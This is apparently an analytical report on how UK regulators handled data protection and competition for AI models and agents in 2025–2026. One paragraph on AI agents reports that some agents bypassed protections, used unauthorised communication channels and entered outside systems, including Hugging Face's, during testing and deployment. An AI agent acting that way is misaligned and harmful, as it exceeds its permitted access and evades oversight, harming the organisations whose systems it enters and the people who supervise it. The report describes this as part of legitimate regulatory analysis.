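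The statement's neutrality between open and closed release therefore accurately reflects what the law permits, but open release is harder for developers. How much harder depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data, a question the ICO had said needed more research. If many models' weights do, the law could push developers towards closed release and reduce the variety that the CMA wants to preserve. The 2025 statement does not discuss that possibility.

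### When is a reading "unduly restrictive"?

Almond and Hayter give no test for this and no example of a reading that would go too far. On data access, the text therefore falls short of the compliance advice that an ICO director promised in February, as Figueiredo reported. A platform that refuses to share data cannot tell from the text whether it is being careful or breaking the law, and its rival cannot tell what evidence would support a complaint.

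The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, took a more formal approach to a related problem. They drafted joint guidelines on how EU data protection law interacts with the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, and held a public consultation. CIPL responded in December 2025.

The UK regulators could reply that a short article is a poor place to set out a general test. Whether a refusal is justified depends on the data, the safeguards and the people affected, and in 2021 they insisted on judging each case separately. Existing law also provides part of the answer, since a firm is plainly too restrictive if it claims that the law forbids a transfer that the law allows with reasonable safeguards. These points explain why the regulators did not write a precise rule, but they could have listed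 the factors they would consider or worked through an example, as the ICO did for controllers and processors in 2024.

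## What the regulators have done since, April 2025 to December 2026

The 2025 statement warned firms against using data protection law to avoid competition, but it gave neither regulator a new way to stop them. Parliament was separately changing the regulators' duties and powers, through one Act for the ICO and another for the CMA.

### The ICO's duty to consider competition

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law in June 2025. It gives the ICO the principal objective of securing an appropriate level of protection for personal data and promoting public trust in how organisations use it. The ICO must also have regard, where relevant, to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, and to matters such as crime prevention, national security and the protection of children. The previous government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill had proposed a similar duty, but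 it fell when the 2024 general election was called. The Act also requires the ICO to consult other regulators from time to time about how its work affects growth, innovation and competition.

A duty to "have regard" is fairly weak. The ICO must consider competition when it writes guidance or chooses cases, but it can still decide that protecting people matters more. The duty doesn't bind firms, so a platform that uses privacy as a pretext does not breach it. But the duty does give the ICO a statutory reason to correct overly strict readings of the law.

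### Strategic market status

The CMA's new powers are stronger but apply to far fewer firms. They come from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on digital markets took effect on 1 January 2025. The CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status in a digital activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. The firm's turnover must also exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. A designation normally lasts five years and does not require the CMA to show that the firm has broken the law.

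The CMA can then impose conduct requirements on the firm. Several types the Act permits address problems the regulators described in 2021. A requirement can stop a firm from using data unfairly, favouring its own products or preventing other firms' products from working with its own. It can also oblige the firm to present options so that users can make informed decisions. For problems that conduct rules would not solve, the CMA can make a "pro-competition intervention", a broader remedy aimed at the source of the firm's power. The CMA can fine a firm that disobeys up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

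The CMA is required by statute to consult the ICO before it uses these powers in a way likely to have a material effect on matters the ICO regulates, but the ICO has no veto. In the Privacy Sandbox case, the ICO's role depended instead on commitments that Google had offered.

This regime fills part of the gap in the 2025 statement. Suppose the CMA had designated the hypothetical platform that refused to share users' messages with a start-up. The CMA could consider requiring the platform to give access. Such a requirement would give the platform a lawful basis under data protection law for sharing the messages, because complying with a legal obligation is one. The platform would still have to limit the transfer and keep the data secure, and it would need a further justification for sharing messages about someone's health or beliefs. If the CMA had not designated the platform, the start-up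 would have to rely on ordinary competition law.

The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms on 22 October. The search designation covers AI Overviews (generated summaries in Google's search results) and AI Mode (a conversational form of search). The CMA left out Google's Gemini assistant but said it would keep that decision under review. Generative AI therefore came under the regime as a feature of search, and the CMA did not designate Google for its foundation models.

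In January 2026 the CMA consulted on a first set of conduct requirements for Google search. One proposal would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Others covered fair ranking, screens for choosing a search engine, and users' ability to move their search data to other services.

The transfer proposal is the closest to the "fair and proportionate" sharing that the 2025 statement encouraged. Because the user starts the transfer, it is easier to justify under data protection law than a bulk order to hand over search records. But it may do less for competition, since a rival would get data only from people who choose to transfer it. The publisher proposal is limited as a privacy measure because a newspaper could withhold its articles from AI Overviews, but the people named in those articles would have no say.

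### The ICO's supervision of developers

The ICO published an AI and biometrics strategy in June 2025. Mondaq's *UK Information Commissioner’s Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* noted that the strategy mentioned special category data in foundation models, one of the issues the 2024 consultation left unclear. The ICO planned formal audits only for police forces under the strategy.

The ICO chose to supervise model developers. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator set up a supervision programme in 2025 and selected 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data.

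The ICO's *We’re influencing change to AI products and services* (January 2026) described changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. The changes improved transparency and security, and in some cases companies stopped processing data until they could meet their legal obligations. The ICO estimated that 18 million people in the UK used AI.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the 11 developers had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It published its expectations of developers in a report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that developers must identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights, and show that their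 safeguards materially reduce risk. The ICO wants proof that safeguards work because the evidence on them in the 2024 consultation was thin.

Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples of the changes. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users, people whose data it may hold although they have never used its products. The policy now explains the separate purposes for which it processes personal data when developing a model. Apple said it would expand its legitimate interests assessment, the document in which a company applies the three-part test for that lawful basis. The new version will cover why Apple processes training data, what safety measures it takes and how it filters data out.

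Both examples address the ICO's 2024 complaint about a lack of transparency, and Apple's could also help the ICO check whether Apple passes the test. But both are changes to documents, so someone who reads Anthropic's policy will better understand what happens to their data but may still be unable to get it out of a model. The ICO's figure of ten includes promises as well as completed changes, so it does not show how much developers had done by October. The ICO says it is monitoring their progress.

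The ICO paused its supervision of the eleventh company, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation, which was still under way in October. Poireault reports that the ICO is investigating X.AI and X Internet Unlimited Company over their processing of personal data in connection with the Grok AI system, and over Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos. A formal investigation can lead to a fine or an order to stop processing, while supervision relies on persuasion, with enforcement available if that fails.

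### Sensitive data and data inside models

In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, lists the five topics covered by the ICO's October report: transparency, lawful basis, individual rights, special category data, and whether models contain personal data. Jameson finds that the UK and EU approaches broadly agree but differ in their documentation requirements and treatment of special category data.

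Special category data is difficult because the developer needs one of the conditions in Article 9 of the GDPR as well as a lawful basis, and Jameson says none of those conditions fits model development neatly. Large-scale scraping is still likely to collect some of this data. A forum post may reveal the writer's illness or religion, and a filter will not catch every such post.

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on web scraping draw on an EU court ruling about search engines to suggest that incidental collection of special category data may sometimes fall outside the Article 9 prohibition. The processing must resemble what a search engine does, the collection must be unintentional and have been hard to predict, and the developer must take measures to prevent the data from being disseminated.

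These draft guidelines do not bind UK developers, but they show how a rule that applies equally to everyone can favour closed release. A developer that runs its own model can keep filtering the model's output, but publishing weights that contain sensitive data may itself disseminate that data.

In 2024 the ICO wanted more research on what models contain. By October 2026 it was pointing to a growing number of reports that people could extract training data from models. Poireault adds that this data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to an online service), which attackers could use to break into systems.

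The ICO accepts that there is still no settled way for people to have their details removed from a model once a developer has trained it on them, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026).

### What the finding on training does to the 2025 position

The ICO acknowledged in October that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, including the duty of data protection by design. Privacy Laws & Business quotes the ICO as saying that it is "proactively raising these boundaries of the law with Government", because industry, regulators and government will need to solve the problem together.

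Almond and Hayter had been more confident in the subtitle of the 2025 statement, where they promised to explain how UK laws "support a diverse range of open and closed-access foundation models". The two positions do not directly contradict each other. Training comes before release, so the law can be neutral between open and closed models even if both kinds of developer struggle to comply when training them. But "support" now looks too strong, because the freedom to choose how to release a model is worth less to a developer that cannot be sure it trained the model lawfully.

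The difficulties are also likely to be greater for open models, because a developer cannot correct copies that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model can filter its answers. This does not erase the data from the model, but it gives the developer more to show a regulator that asks whether its safeguards materially reduce risk.

Better technology could narrow this gap. The ICO expects privacy-enhancing techniques to mature and says they may allow stronger protection without making models less useful. Developers of open models would gain the most from reliable ways to clean training data or remove personal data from a finished model, because they must do this work before release.

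The finding gives some support to the law firm Freeths, which questioned in 2025 whether existing law was adequate. But Freeths had stronger transparency duties in mind, and a government that hears developers find the law hard to follow might relax it instead. The government was already gathering views through a call for evidence on data regulation and AI. Privacy International's *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, dated 25 September 2026, set out where the campaign group thought the framework worked and where it needed improvement.

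For now, the ICO is using its discretion. In 2024 it warned that developers might be acting unlawfully if they had no way to handle requests about data in a trained model. In 2026, with no solution yet for removing such data, it publicised the commitments of ten developers and said its approach would remain "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". This is understandable, since forcing widely used models off the market would be drastic. But the CMA worried in 2024 that companies that trained models before the law became clear would keep a competitive lead over later entrants, and a long period of tolerance followed by strict rules would have that effect.

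Businesses that use the models also face legal uncertainty. Osborne Clarke had pointed out that the ICO did not address, in its 2024 response, whether a deployer becomes liable when the developer trained the model unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board had given an opinion on that question, but it is not among the five topics that Jameson lists from the October report. The retailer with a chatbot could therefore follow every rule about its customers' messages and still not know whether it would be liable if the model had been trained unlawfully.

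### Guidance still in preparation

According to Osborne Clarke, the ICO had planned to update its main AI guidance after Parliament changed data protection law, and to align it with the 2025 statement. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) reports that key parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act took effect on 5 February 2026. One of them relaxed the rules on significant, fully automated decisions about people. The general prohibition now applies only when such decisions are based at least partly on special category data, which gives firms more freedom to let AI systems make them.

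In January 2026 two ministers asked the ICO for a plan to enable safe AI innovation. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May that its priorities for the next 12 months included a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on AI agents. The code will be statutory, so courts will have to take it into account where relevant, and it should carry more legal weight than the 2025 statement. The code was still forthcoming in November 2026.

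### AI agents

The regulators' joint work then moved on to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending emails with limited supervision. Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications* describes an innovation hub that the DRCF launched in October 2025 to advise firms, with agents as its first topic. Slaughter and May also notes that the ICO presented its own report on agents as early-stage thinking. In *Innovation opportunities*, however, the ICO is firm that every developer and deployer must at least comply with data protection law, and that agents must never take actions that break the law.

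According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some AI agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, during recent testing and deployment. On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which ran until 20 November. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

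That leaves open which company has to comply. Heaton, a consultant, tells businesses that responsibility lies mostly with the business using the agent rather than the company that built it. This is a sensible warning, but it oversimplifies the law. In 2024 the ICO thought the developer and deployer of a closed model would often be joint controllers. The case for sharing responsibility could be stronger when an agent chooses its own steps within limits set by its developer.

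The four DRCF members issued a joint statement on 30 October. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) says the statement covers their current work, their plans to cooperate and how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the Minister for AI, setting out what the regulators expect of firms that bring these agents to market. The forum thus kept the 2025 approach of explaining how regulators' existing rules apply to a new technology, but extended it to financial services and communications.

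The ICO also returned to online advertising, the subject of much of the 2021 statement. Its *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, examines adverts in chatbots, agents that shop for consumers, and "walled gardens", the closed advertising systems of large platforms. The paper's compliance advice falls under seven headings, including user choice and trust across the supply chain, but none is about rivals' access to data.

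Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement the same day, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had told it about the launch in advance and, after discussions, had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA did not say which terms had changed. It is still in talks with Meta and will review how Muse works in practice.

The CMA's statement is more specific about choice than the 2025 text. Suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations at sign-up, and give them the right information at the right time while they use it. People need to understand the consequences of giving the agent more access to their information or more freedom to act, and must be able to change these settings easily. In joint tips published with the statement, the CMA and ICO advise people to check what an agent can do without asking them, and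 whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. They also suggest starting with the most limited mode.

These tips leave some of the work to users, who have limited time and tend to accept defaults, as the regulators recognised in 2021. The CMA says suppliers must put customers' safety and interests at the heart of the design, but it does not say that the most limited mode should be the default.

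On accountability, the CMA considers a shorter supply chain than the one in the 2025 statement. Almond and Hayter were mainly concerned with what a developer tells the business that deploys its model. Meta offers Muse directly to the public, so the CMA looks at what the supplier tells the consumer. The terms must match the marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong.

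The CMA says much less about data access. It discusses what a user lets an agent see, but not whether a competing agent should be able to reach the same data. That question matters for Meta, which also runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. If Meta allowed Muse to read a user's messages but refused a rival agent on privacy grounds, this would closely resemble the case the regulators warned about in March 2025. The CMA's statement is explicitly about consumer protection, so the omission does not mean the CMA has abandoned the warning.

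Almond and Hayter said the regulators would publish an update if their views changed. Neither regulator appears to have published one by December 2026, and the CMA did not discuss open and closed release in its statement on Muse.
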